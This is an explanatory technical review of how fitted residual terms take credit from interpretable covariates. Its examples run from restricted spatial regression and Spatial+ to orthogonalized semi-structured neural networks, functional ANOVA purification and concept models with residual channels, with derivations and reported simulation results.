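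bias = Σ wₖxₖzₖ / Σ wₖxₖ²

Suppose a covariate has a regional part and a local part, each with a variance of 1. The spatial model gives regional patterns a weight of 0.1 and local patterns a weight of 1. The hidden cause exactly follows one part of the covariate.

| Hidden cause follows | Bias, plain regression | Bias, spatial model |
|---|---|---|
| The covariate's regional part | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| The covariate's local part | 0.5 | 0.91 |
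| A covariate with only regional variation | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the hidden cause is almost the same in neighbouring districts but the covariate differs, so comparing neighbours removes most of the bias. In the second row, the spatial model gives little weight to the regional variation, which is free of confounding, so the bias nearly doubles. In the last row, neighbours do not differ in the covariate, so comparing them cannot reduce the bias.

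Pim and colleagues report that Paciorek found all three behaviours, including the one where a spatial model makes the bias worse. In Paciorek's analysis of black carbon pollution and birth weight, controlling for broad spatial patterns appeared to reduce the bias but made the estimated effect of pollution less certain.

The formula also shows that the bias depends on the penalty. With no penalty, all the weights on spatial patterns would be zero, and the bias from a hidden spatial cause would disappear, provided that the covariate had some variation that the spatial term could not reproduce. This is the unpenalised joint fit from the previous section, with its usual increase in variance.

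Larger samples help only under certain conditions. According to Pim and colleagues, Gilbert, Ogburn and Datta (2024) proved that the standard spatial estimator converges to the true coefficient if the covariate has some non-spatial variation. Datta and Stein (2025) found that, on a two-dimensional map, no method can reliably recover the coefficient if the covariate is smoother than the hidden cause by more than one unit on a standard smoothness scale.

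### Restricted spatial regression

Reich, Hodges and Zadnik proposed a different solution for the Slovenia data. They reasoned that analysts add a spatial term only to get the uncertainty right, so the term should not change the coefficient. Their method, restricted spatial regression, forces the random effect to be orthogonal to the covariates.

The derivation takes a few lines. The matrix P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ projects a map onto the covariates, which means that Pγ is the part of the random effect that X can express linearly. Splitting γ into Pγ and (I − P)γ gives

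Xb + γ = X[b + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀγ] + (I − P)γ

Guan and Haran (2016), in *A Computationally Efficient Projection-Based Approach for Spatial Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, write the expression in square brackets as a new coefficient, b̃. The restricted model is then

y = Xb̃ + (I − P)γ + noise

The fitted b̃ has to leave errors that are orthogonal to the covariates:

Xᵀ[y − Xb̃ − (I − P)γ] = 0

But Xᵀ(I − P) is zero, so γ drops out and

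b̃ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

This is the estimate from the plain regression, and it stays the same whatever form the random effect takes. In the unrestricted model, the estimate is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(y − γ̂), where γ̂ is the fitted spatial random effect. Because the formula subtracts γ̂ from y, any part of γ̂ that resembles the covariate changes the estimate.

Restriction therefore applies the features-first rule from the previous section to a model that still has a spatial term. Hodges and Reich acknowledged that the method assigns to the covariates everything that the covariates and the spatial term could both explain.

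In Khan and Calder's refit of the Slovenian data, the restricted model gave the same coefficient as the plain regression, −0.137, and the same interval, −0.175 to −0.098. Urdangarin and colleagues also compared the models' fit using WAIC, a score that penalises complexity and is lower for better models. The plain regression scored 1,146.8, the unrestricted spatial model 1,083.0, and the restricted one 1,082.7. The coefficient is −0.035 in the unrestricted model and −0.135 in the restricted one, but the two fit almost equally well, so an analyst choosing by fit would have no reason to prefer either coefficient.

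### The case against restriction

Reich and colleagues expected the restricted model's uncertainty to lie between that of the plain regression and that of the unrestricted spatial model. Hanks and colleagues (2015) were among the first to report trouble. They extended restriction to data recorded at points on a continuous map, and ran simulations in which some covariates had no effect. Pim and colleagues report that the restricted model produced more false positives as the distance over which places resembled each other increased, and that it did poorly when the true spatial effect was free to overlap with the covariates. (The papers call these false positives Type-S errors. They occur when a 95 per cent interval excludes zero although the true coefficient is zero.)

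Khan and Calder showed that the problem is not fully explained by the mismatch between the simulated data and the restricted model, which many researchers had blamed. They proved that for normally distributed outcomes the restricted model has the same posterior mean as a regression that ignores space, and that its posterior variance is usually no larger. The variance result requires a condition on the priors and on how much spatial variation the covariates leave unexplained, which they argue typical applications meet. Restriction therefore tends to make the analyst more certain than a regression that ignores space would, which is the opposite of what its inventors intended.

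The reason is a form of overfitting. In both models, the variance of the coefficients is (XᵀX)⁻¹ multiplied by an estimate of the noise variance. The plain regression estimates the noise from everything the covariates don't explain. The restricted model's random effect absorbs some of this leftover variation, so the noise estimate falls. But because the random effect is orthogonal to the covariates, it adds no uncertainty to their coefficients. Adding columns of meaningless numbers orthogonal to the covariates could produce the same result. As Khan and Calder added spatial patterns to a restricted model of average SAT verbal scores in 48 US states, the coefficients stayed about the same and their variances tended to fall.

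They then ran simulations on the map of the 48 states, with 1,000 datasets for each way of generating the data. The covariate varied smoothly and had a true coefficient of 2. The coverage of a 95 per cent interval, meaning the share of datasets in which it contains the true value, should be about 95 per cent. In a further simulation, they generated data from a plain linear model, left one spatially varying covariate out of the analysis, and tested another whose true coefficient was zero.

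| Model fitted | Coverage when the spatial effect can overlap with the covariate | Coverage when the spatial effect is orthogonal to it | False positives with a covariate left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 84.6% | 98.5% | 13.9% |
| Restricted | 72.5% | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Unrestricted spatial | 95.3% | 99.4% | 3.7% |

The restricted model had the lowest coverage in both cases, even when the data came from that model. Its interval never contained the true value in a dataset where the plain regression's interval missed it. It also had by far the most false positives, because it had the same bias as the plain regression but narrower intervals.

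The results were different for count data. Khan and Calder simulated 100 datasets for each setting on the map of Slovenia. When the spatial effect could overlap with the covariate, the intervals from the plain and restricted models each contained the true coefficient 14 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for the unrestricted model. Restriction was no worse than plain regression here, but neither gave reliable intervals. However, when coefficients are as small as those in the real Slovenian data, the unrestricted model rarely detects an effect that exists.

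Zimmerman and Ver Hoef (2022) reached a similar conclusion without Bayesian methods. They showed mathematically that restricted models have narrower confidence intervals than plain regressions. Pim and colleagues quote their conclusion that restriction is "bad statistical practice and should be avoided". But Zimmerman and Ver Hoef found that restriction does little harm to predictions at new locations. For a fixed spatial covariance, the best linear prediction is the same with and without it.

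A simpler objection applies even if the intervals are corrected. A hidden cause that confounds the covariate is, by definition, correlated with it. Dupont, Marques and Kneib argue that a model that makes the spatial term orthogonal to the covariate assumes that this correlation is zero. Such a model can't correct for confounding and gives the same biased estimate as a regression without the spatial term.

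### What the defenders say

Guan and Haran (2019), in *Fast expectation-maximization algorithms for spatial generalized linear mixed models*, summarise the disagreement between Hodges and Reich and Hanks and colleagues. Hodges and Reich wanted to remove Pγ because it is confounded with the covariates. Hanks and colleagues replied that its effect does not go away but becomes part of the coefficient. They therefore proposed fitting the restricted model, which can be easier to compute with, and correcting the coefficient afterwards:

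b = b̃ − (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀγ

The analyst applies this to each sample from the posterior distribution, using the full random effect for γ.

Bradley (2024) makes a broader defence along the same lines. According to Pim and colleagues, Bradley argues that the critics wrongly treat b and b̃ as the same quantity. If restriction is only a change of variables, it leads to the same inferences as the standard spatial model.

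This is a good defence of the algebra, but it abandons the original purpose. In the Slovenian data, the correction would in principle move the coefficient from −0.137 back towards the unrestricted model's value, which Reich and colleagues regarded as the problem. Which coefficient to use depends on the question. The coefficient b̃ describes how cancer rates vary with socioeconomic status, including the effects of everything that varies with status. A health ministry deciding where to build clinics may want this. Someone who wants to know whether higher incomes would prevent cancer needs b, and can use b̃ only if no hidden cause of cancer is correlated with income.

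Khan and Calder's simulations support part of Bradley's argument. The restricted model's coverage was 72.5 per cent when b and b̃ differed, but 93.8 per cent when the spatial effect was orthogonal to the covariate, which makes b and b̃ equal. Much of the low coverage therefore comes from comparing b̃ with the wrong target. However, the plain regression did better in both cases and is much faster. Khan and Calder cite an example in which it took under a minute, while a restricted model took more than six hours.

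### Spatial+

Dupont, Wood and Augustin (2022) proposed a method called Spatial+, which changes the covariate instead of the random effect. It has two steps:

1. Fit a smooth map to the covariate and keep what is left, r.
2. Regress the outcome on r together with a spatial term.

The model in the second step is

y = br + f⁺ + noise

where f⁺ is a smooth map that absorbs both the original spatial effect and the covariate's smooth part. This resembles the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell procedure from the previous section. Restriction gives the shared variation to the covariate, whereas Spatial+ leaves it in the spatial term. The method works best in the situation that Paciorek identified, where the hidden cause is broad and the covariate also varies locally.

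Urdangarin and colleagues compared the methods on a map of 70 districts in Uttar Pradesh, India. The observed covariate was each district's ratio of women to men, and they set its true coefficient to 0.2. They generated counts that also depended on an additional spatial pattern and on a second covariate, which they left out of the fitted models. The table shows the average estimate over 100 datasets for three correlations between the two covariates. For Spatial+, the results depend on how the first step models the covariate's smooth part.

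| Model fitted | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Unrestricted spatial | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Restricted | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Spatial+, 5 broad patterns removed | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Spatial+, 20 broad patterns removed | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Spatial+, smooth spline surface removed | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

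The estimates from the first three models are too high, even at a correlation of 0.2, because the additional spatial pattern was also correlated with the observed covariate. Urdangarin and colleagues conclude that Spatial+ seems to come closest to the true value, although its standard errors may be too large.

However, the best version of Spatial+ varied from column to column, and an analyst with real data couldn't identify it without knowing the true coefficient. The estimates may also be on a different scale from the true coefficient. Urdangarin and colleagues rescaled r to have a variance of 1 before the second step. If the reported coefficients are still in those units, they measure the effect of one standard deviation of r, which is smaller than one standard deviation of the covariate. The correct value would then be below 0.2 and would fall as the first step removed more of the covariate's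 variation, so an estimate of 0.19 could still be biased and one of 0.11 could be correct.

The false-positive rates do not depend on units. In a companion simulation, the hidden covariate had no effect and the analysts included it in the fitted models. With the additional ICAR pattern and a correlation of 0.5, the plain regression gave false positives in 95 per cent of datasets and the restricted model in 96 per cent. The unrestricted spatial model and most versions of Spatial+ gave none. Zero is below the expected 5 per cent, which suggests that their intervals were too wide. In the main simulation, the unrestricted model's standard errors were about two to four times as large as the actual spread of its estimates.

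Spatial+ can also remove a real association. When Pim and colleagues applied it to data from Slovenia, the coefficient of socioeconomic status fell close to zero. They suggest that the method had filtered out the broad spatial patterns that contained the association. If status affects cancer but varies little between neighbouring municipalities, Spatial+ leaves little variation for detecting the effect.

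### Causal approaches

Gilbert and colleagues (2021) asked what would have to be true for location to replace a cause that nobody measured. As Pim and colleagues explain, the answer includes two assumptions beyond the usual ones of causal inference:

- The hidden cause is a function of location. Two people at the same place then have the same value of it, and adjusting for location adjusts for the cause.
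- The covariate can take its full range of values at any location. If location determined the covariate completely, there would be nothing to compare at a given place.

The second assumption is close to Paciorek's condition on scale. The covariate must still vary within a small neighbourhood where the hidden cause barely changes. Gilbert and colleagues also expect the coefficient to change after adjusting for a confounder. They argue that restricted regression does not address confounding at all, because it assumes there is none.

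Several methods build on this reasoning. Papadogeorgou, Choirat and Zigler (2019) match treated and untreated places that are close together and had similar chances of treatment given their measured characteristics. Wiecha, Hoppin and Reich (2025) use flexible spatial models to predict both the covariate and the outcome, then relate the two sets of residuals. Guan and colleagues (2022) separate the data into spatial frequencies, and one version of their method assumes that confounding disappears at the finest scales.

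These methods make the necessary assumptions explicit, but the data can't fully test them. For example, a cause that varies from street to street would violate the assumption about fine scales, but it might not show up in district-level data. Pim and colleagues also report that Gilbert and colleagues found spatial confounding methods extremely sensitive to errors in the model, especially when effects are nonlinear or differ between places.

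### The verdict of the 2026 review

Pim and colleagues compared the main methods on six real datasets. Some results were similar across methods, such as the effect of a tree's age on its growth in a forestry dataset, which was about the same in every model. But in data on malaria in the Gambia, the plain regression found clear associations with mosquito nets and green vegetation. These associations remained significant under restriction but not under the standard spatial models or Spatial+. Nobody knows the true coefficients in these datasets, so the comparison can't establish which method is right.

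The review concludes that restricted regression revived interest in the problem but relies on strong assumptions and has poor coverage. It describes Spatial+ as promising, though choosing how to model the covariate's smooth part is cumbersome and there is no established way to check how much that choice matters. The review does not settle on one replacement for restricted regression. The theory it describes suggests that analysts should first ask at what scale a hidden cause is likely to vary, since this determines whether a spatial term will help.

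### What carries over to neural networks

These statisticians were not writing about neural networks, so the parallels below are an inference from the shared algebra. The parallels apply to fitted residuals, not to remainders.

Some criticisms of restriction apply less to neural networks than to spatial statistics. Khan and Calder's result on variance matters a great deal in a dataset of 48 states, but less when an engineer can run a network on millions of inputs. Bias in the coefficient remains a problem at any sample size, because restriction assigns all the shared variation to the covariate.

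| Spatial statistics | Neural networks | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| A covariate and a random effect can explain the same variation | A named feature and a fitted residual can do the same | Yes |
| The penalty on the random effect changes the coefficient | The residual's size, penalty and learning rate can change it | Yes |
| Restriction returns the plain regression's coefficient | Orthogonalization gives linearly shared variation to the features | Yes, if both parts enter the output linearly and the fit uses squared error |
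| The covariate must vary at a finer scale than the hidden cause | The feature must vary while the residual's information stays fixed | Yes, but distance on a map has no direct equivalent |
| Researchers can rarely change a covariate and hold everything else fixed | An experimenter can set a feature and hold the residual fixed | No, intervention is possible |
| Nobody knows the function that produces the disease | The weights specify the network's function exactly | No for claims about the network, yes for claims about what it was trained to predict |
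| A few hundred districts leave considerable sampling noise | An engineer can usually test many more inputs | Mostly no, though results can still vary between training runs |

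## Orthogonalizing a neural network against the interpretable part

Statisticians have also built the projection from restricted spatial regression into neural networks. They had added a deep network to a regression to get the network's accuracy while keeping the regression's readable coefficients, but the network could then absorb the effects that the coefficients were meant to show.

A sum of this kind is called a semi-structured regression. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2021), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, used one to predict the prices of 3,504 Airbnb listings in Munich. The readable part had a coefficient for each number of beds, a curve for the review score and a map of location effects. Neural networks handled the photographs, the written descriptions and the interactions between the listed features. With a single network, the model is

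η = Xb + Uγ

X and b are the named features and their coefficients, as before. U holds the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, one row per example, and γ holds their weights. η is the prediction or, for a yes-or-no outcome, the log-odds.

The network is a fitted residual. It often receives the same features as X because it is meant to capture what the readable part misses, but a network that can learn a curve can also learn a straight line. In *deepregression*, a paper on their software package, Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2021) generated 1,000 examples of y = 2x + noise and fitted a coefficient for x alongside a network that also received x. The coefficient was 0.91, compared with 2.01 in an ordinary regression.

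Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, defines the condition that rules this out. The readable part is identified if no nonzero vector ξ gives a second split

η = (Xb − ξ) + (Uγ + ξ)

that fits equally well. This equation is true of any ξ, so the definition only makes sense if the model could actually produce both of the shifted parts. In the example, the network can learn any multiple of x, so the coefficient is not identified. The definition does not require the network's own weights to be unique, which they almost never are.

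### The orthogonalization cell

Rügamer, Kolb and Klein make the readable part identifiable with an orthogonalization cell, which sits between the network's last hidden layer and its output. On each pass, the model does the following:

1. It computes the hidden-layer outputs U for the current examples.
2. It builds the projection matrix P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ from the named features of the same examples.
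3. It replaces U with Ũ = (I − P)U. This subtracts from each column of U whatever a linear regression on X would predict.
4. It multiplies Ũ by γ and adds Xb.

Suppose there are three examples, with x = −1, 0 and 1, and one hidden unit that computes x + x². Its outputs are 0, 0 and 2. Regressing them on x gives a slope of 1, so the cell subtracts x and passes on 1, 0 and 1, which is x². The coefficient b now has to account for the linear part, since only the x² term remains in the network.

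The paper's identifiability theorem says that the linear part is identified once Ũ replaces U. To see why, suppose that two splits give the same predictions:

Xb + Ũγ = Xb′ + Ũ′γ′

Rearranging gives X(b − b′) = Ũ′γ′ − Ũγ. The left side is a linear combination of the columns of X, and the right side is orthogonal to all of them. Both sides must therefore be zero, so Xb = Xb′. If the columns of X are linearly independent, then b = b′ as well.

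With the cell switched on, the coefficient in the software example rose from 0.91 to 2.002. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein also ran a harder test with ten interacting features, each with a linear and a nonlinear effect. The true linear effects ranged from 0.2 to 2. The projection determines how to split the prediction but can't remove noise from it, so the root mean squared error of the estimates rose from 0.01 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.17 when it was 1 and 1.27 when it was 10. The paper calls these errors reasonably small relative to the effects, but 1.27 is larger than many of the effects.

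Orthogonalization also does not make the two parts learn at the same speed. For the Airbnb model, the researchers first fitted the interpretable part alone, then started joint training from its coefficients.

### Why projecting during training can fail

Rügamer proves that if there are more examples than columns in X, a model with the cell can represent every prediction that the same model can represent without it, but difficulties arise in training.

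Training usually uses small batches, and the cell builds P from the current batch. If X has as many independent columns as the batch has examples, those columns can fit any pattern in the batch, so I − P is zero and the network contributes nothing. This can easily happen when the readable part contains curves, because each curve needs several columns. Four curves with nine columns each would be enough in batches of 32.

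The method also drops the network if the whole dataset has too few examples. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein defend this as a property of the method, because dropping the network is then the only way to keep the interpretable part identifiable.

The cell also makes each prediction depend on the other examples in the batch. This adds an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the batch size, and Rügamer shows that switching the cell off after training avoids it. The cell also slows training, which is harder to fix. In his simulations with ten features, the model needed several times as many iterations with the cell as without it.

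### Correcting the split after training

Rügamer's alternative, post-hoc orthogonalization, trains the model with no constraint and moves the linear effects afterwards. Let ζ = Uγ be the trained network's output on the training data. The correction has three steps:

1. Regress ζ on X, which gives the coefficients a = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀζ.
2. Replace b with b + a.
3. Replace the network's output with ζ − Xa.

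The predictions stay the same because

Xb + ζ = X(b + a) + (ζ − Xa)

If training left x with a coefficient of 0.3 and the network learned 0.7x + x², the correction gives x a coefficient of 1 on the three examples above. A computer can add up XᵀX and Xᵀζ batch by batch, so the method works on very large datasets. Rügamer applied it to records of US flights. The correction hardly changed most effects on delays, but it increased those of scheduled departure and arrival times, because the network had learned part of them.

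In simulations with true coefficients between −2.5 and 2.5, the uncorrected model's root mean squared error was mostly above 1.5. Guessing zero for every coefficient would have been about as accurate. Both forms of orthogonalization generally recovered the coefficients well, though the cell sometimes did worse.

They differed more in predictive accuracy. The table shows the mean squared error on six standard datasets, using the larger networks.

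| Dataset | Additive model alone | Network alone | Cell during training | Correction after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 119 | 22 | 113 | 14 |
| Concrete | 7.1 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 140 | 63 | 120 | 57 |
| Energy | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Forest fires | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Yacht | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

The model with the cell did little better than the additive model on any of the datasets. Rügamer found that on the airfoil data the model's network had almost no effect. Such a model meets the definition of identifiability, but only because there is hardly any residual to compete with the features.

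If training penalised the readable curves for being too wiggly, an ordinary regression in step 1 takes too much from the network, so Rügamer applies the same penalty to that regression.

### What the coefficients measure

As in restricted spatial regression, the corrected coefficients are those of a plain regression, provided that the model minimises squared error and training reaches the minimum without a penalty:

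b + a = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀη = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The network improves the predictions, but an analyst could have obtained the same coefficients without it. This is why the software example gave nearly the same estimate with the cell (2.002) as with ordinary regression (2.010).

Judging from the algebra, the coefficients can therefore be confounded in the same way. In the earlier example of two correlated cues, if the network supplies texture and the analyst orthogonalizes the network against roundness, roundness gets a coefficient of 1.9 instead of 1. The method assigns linearly shared variation to the named features whether or not they caused it.

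Rügamer, Kolb and Klein limit this problem by applying the cell only to networks that share inputs with the interpretable part. If texture came from a separate measurement, the cell would not be applied, and a joint fit could find the correct coefficient. But the software checks only for shared variables, and two different variables can carry the same information, as when a photograph of a flat shows how many beds it has. In such cases the analyst has to choose between imposing the projection by hand, which may give a confounded coefficient, and omitting it, which may leave the coefficient unidentified.

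*NObSP* (2026) divides a trained network's output among its input features using an oblique projection instead of an orthogonal one. An orthogonal projection onto roundness keeps everything that varies with roundness, whereas an oblique projection onto roundness along texture keeps only what roundness contributes in a joint fit. It would therefore give roundness a coefficient of 1 in this example. The result is unique only if the two features' sets of possible effects don't overlap, so the method would fail if the other feature were an exact copy of roundness.

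### Interactions can also take credit

An interaction is an effect that depends on two or more features together, and a main effect is what one feature contributes by itself. A flexible interaction term can absorb main effects, just as a network can absorb linear ones. *SCAN* (2026) gives a short example:

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

The two sides are equal for all values of x₁ and x₂. But the main effect of x₁ is positive on the left and negative on the right.

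The functional ANOVA decomposition resolves this by letting an interaction contain only what main effects can't express. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020) compute it with a procedure they call purification. They average each row and column of an interaction table, weighting each cell by how common it is, and move these averages into the main effects. They repeat this until every row and column averages zero, then move the average of each main effect into the intercept.

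A small table is enough to do this by hand. Suppose a model gives a fruit a score of 1 if it is both round and smooth, and 0 otherwise. Someone could write this as an interaction with no main effects:

| | Not smooth | Smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Not round | 0 | 0 |
| Round | 0 | 1 |

If the four combinations are equally common, purification goes as follows:

1. The rows average 0 and 0.5. Moving these averages into the main effect of roundness leaves 0 and 0 in the top row, and −0.5 and 0.5 in the bottom row.
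2. The columns now average −0.25 and 0.25. These become the main effect of smoothness.
3. The main effect of roundness, 0 or 0.5, averages 0.25. Moving this into the intercept leaves −0.25 for fruit that isn't round and 0.25 for fruit that is.

The purified interaction is

| | Not smooth | Smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Not round | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Round | −0.25 | 0.25 |

For a round, smooth fruit, the intercept, the two main effects and the interaction are each 0.25, and they add up to the original score of 1. The first table had no main effects, but after purification roundness, smoothness and their interaction each account for a third of the variance. Lengerich and colleagues point out that a model that requires only one of the two properties has the same kind of interaction. Its purified table is the one above with the signs reversed.

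Purification can remove strange results from real models. In a model of California house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean until it was purified. Purification can still change a model even when its main effects were fitted first. Lengerich and colleagues fitted a model this way to predict deaths in intensive care, and purification substantially changed the main effect of blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function.

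### How the assumed data change the answer

The weighted averages depend on which fruit the analyst expects to see. Suppose that half of all fruit is round and that smoothness is unrelated to roundness. The table shows the main effects for the same scoring rule as smooth fruit becomes more common. A main effect is the difference in score between fruit with and without a property.

| Share of fruit that is smooth | Main effect of roundness | Main effect of smoothness | Roundness's share of the variance |
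|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 82% |

When 90 per cent of fruit is smooth, a round fruit scores 0.9 on average and any other fruit scores 0, so roundness usually decides the score. When smooth fruit is rare, most round fruit also scores 0. Each population gives a correct main effect for roundness, but that effect means little unless the analyst names the population.

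*Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) also notes that the decomposition depends on the chosen distribution. Lengerich and colleagues studied a model trained to imitate COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and found that the strength of the model's main effects varied considerably with the distribution they assumed.

Correlated features make the choice harder. *SCAN* weights each combination as if the features were independent, which is simple but counts combinations that may never occur. Using the real joint distribution avoids this, but *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) explains that when features depend on each other, their components are no longer all orthogonal, so the components' variances need not add up to the total variance.

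If some combinations never occur, there may be no unique answer. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) attributes this to the data and concludes that any similar method would have the same problem. If all the round fruit in a dataset is smooth and all the smooth fruit is round, two cells of the table are empty, so the data can't separate the effects of roundness, smoothness and their interaction.

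### Nonlinear copies and new data

The orthogonalization cell removes only linear copies of a feature. In the example with x = −1, 0 and 1, it left x² in the network, even though x² depends only on x. *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities* (2024) extends the operation to models with nonlinear parts, where the standard version can leave predictions correlated with a feature it was supposed to remove. An analyst can also add nonlinear functions of the features, such as x², to X so that the cell removes those too, but the extra columns make the batch problem worse.

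Low correlation is not enough to separate features either. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) trained models that learn a separate curve for each feature, with a penalty on correlation between the curves. A stronger penalty made the curves less correlated, but they still depended on each other nonlinearly. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising nonlinear dependence as well, as the independence penalties used in concept models aim to do.

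Two different sets of features can also predict almost equally well. In simulated data, the outcome depended directly on features 1, 5 and 6, and feature 5 was the square of feature 3 plus a little noise. A model with the correct three features had a test error of 0.528. Replacing feature 5 with feature 3 raised the error only to 0.539, an increase of about one standard deviation across training runs. A method that always returns a single set of features could therefore return the wrong one.

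A projection also depends on the data used to compute it. For the function x + x², the linear coefficient is 1 on the inputs −1, 0 and 1. On the inputs 0, 1 and 2, regressing x² on x without an intercept gives a slope of 1.8, so the linear coefficient becomes 2.8. Rügamer's procedure for new data keeps the coefficients from the training data. This keeps the explanation stable, but the two parts may no longer be orthogonal on the new data.

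### How much the readable part explains

A coefficient can be unique and still describe only a small part of the model. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, make this point about credit scoring, where a lender may have to explain its decisions. They combine a logistic regression with an orthogonalized network and propose three checks:

- the readable part's share of the variance in the log-odds of default
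- how often the readable part alone would lead to a different decision
- how often the full model contradicts a coefficient's sign, by lowering the predicted risk when a feature moves in the direction that the coefficient associates with higher risk

The last of these can happen with the function x + x². Its coefficient for x is 1 on the original three examples, but raising x slightly from −1 lowers the output.

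Medina-Olivares and colleagues tested the checks on simulated data with 10,000 examples and six features. When the true relationship was linear, the interpretable part accounted for between 0.98 and 1 of the score's variance, and using it alone almost never changed the decision. When they added curves and interactions, its share fell to between 0.44 and 0.56. The coefficients are equally well identified in both cases, but in the second they leave out about half of the score's variance.

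*LiD-GLM* (Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues, 2026) adds a network correction to each feature before multiplying the result by the feature's coefficient. To restrict the network, it limits how quickly the corrections can change as the features change. If the limit is below 1, each corrected feature always rises with the original. It then applies a version of post-hoc orthogonalization.

This worked well on a small dataset of cars, where the model predicted fuel economy better than a linear model did. The corrections changed at a rate of at most 0.52, although the limit was 0.99. The coefficients stayed fairly close to the linear model's. The coefficient for horsepower changed the most, from −3.29 to −2.49.

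Stroke prediction in a dataset of about 41,000 patients was most accurate with limits between about 13 and 15. At those limits, each corrected feature is no longer guaranteed to rise with the original. A low limit still improved on logistic regression, so the analyst has to decide how much accuracy to give up for coefficients that describe the model well.

Splittgerber and colleagues also calculate the share of each corrected feature's variance that comes from the original feature. For body mass index in the stroke data, this share rounded to 100 per cent, which suggests that the coefficient describes the feature's effect almost completely. But the predictions changed nonlinearly with body mass index, probably because the network had also used it to correct other features, such as hypertension.

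## Experiments on concept models trained with a residual channel

Concept models allow the most direct test of how much credit a fitted residual takes, because the residual channel is a separate part of the network. An experimenter can scramble it, switch it off, or train the same model without it, and compare the results.

Engineers add a residual channel because a model restricted to an incomplete list of concepts loses accuracy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose developers tested removing the residual. The concepts' share of the model's internal state rose to 100 per cent by construction, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, and the developers kept the residual.

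One way to keep the residual from taking credit from the concepts is to fit it last. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start from a trained network and find a direction in its activations for each concept. They train a sparse linear predictor on the concept scores, freeze it, and then fit a second linear predictor on the full activation so that the sum of their outputs matches the label. On the 100 image classes of CIFAR-100, the original network classified 70.1 per cent of images correctly, the concepts alone 52.0 per cent, and the concepts plus the residual 68.0 per cent.

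Because the concept predictor is frozen, the residual can't change its coefficients. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual mainly corrected wrong predictions, but they warn that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. The residual can also capture some of what the concepts express, because its input is the whole activation, including the concept directions, and the sparsity penalty on the concept predictor leaves part of the concepts' effect unfitted.

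Joint training gives less control over what an extra unit learns. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a test in which one concept had no labels and the model had a spare unit that could have learned it. The unit did not consistently learn that concept, and in some runs it carried information about the two labeled concepts.

### Testing the models with wrong concepts

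Zabounidis and colleagues compared four versions of the channel in 2023. All four models learned to predict the label from the true concept labels and the channel together. They differed in what kept the channel apart from the concepts:

- nothing
- a penalty on the correlation between concepts and channel
- iterative normalization, which transforms the concepts and the channel together so that their entries are roughly uncorrelated
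- a penalty on an estimate of their mutual information, which is zero only if the two are statistically independent

After training, the researchers replaced the concept scores with the true labels, then with the scores of another image chosen at random. In a separate test, they put arbitrary values into the residual channel. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the concepts indicate only the group of five classes an image belongs to.

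| Model | Unchanged | True concepts | Random concepts | Random channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| Unrestricted channel | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| Correlation penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
| Iterative normalization | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |

All four models with a channel are equally accurate, but three of them barely use the concepts. Giving these three the wrong group lowers their accuracy by one percentage point, while scrambling the channel reduces it to near chance. The model with the mutual-information penalty needs both the concepts and the channel. With a random channel, its accuracy is 11 per cent, the same as the model with no channel. This suggests that it takes the group from the concepts and uses the channel to choose within the group.

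The correlation penalty probably fails because the channel can keep a nonlinear copy of the concepts. The published formula also omits the covariance between each concept and the channel unit with the same number. If the code does the same, even some linear copies go unpenalized. For channels of 8 to 32 units on CIFAR-100, the estimated mutual information explained 79 to 88 per cent of the variance in accuracy with true concepts, while correlation explained at most 13 per cent.

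Correct concept labels alone are a weak test of whether a model relies on its concepts. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the researchers used concepts that were sufficient to identify the species. With true concepts, iterative normalization and the mutual-information penalty both gave 96 per cent accuracy. With random concepts, accuracy fell to 19 per cent under the mutual-information penalty but only to 60 per cent under iterative normalization. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also intervenes with both correct and incorrect values, because a model that bypasses its concepts should gain little from correct values and lose little from incorrect ones. It describes the result as responsiveness, not as a direct measurement of leakage.

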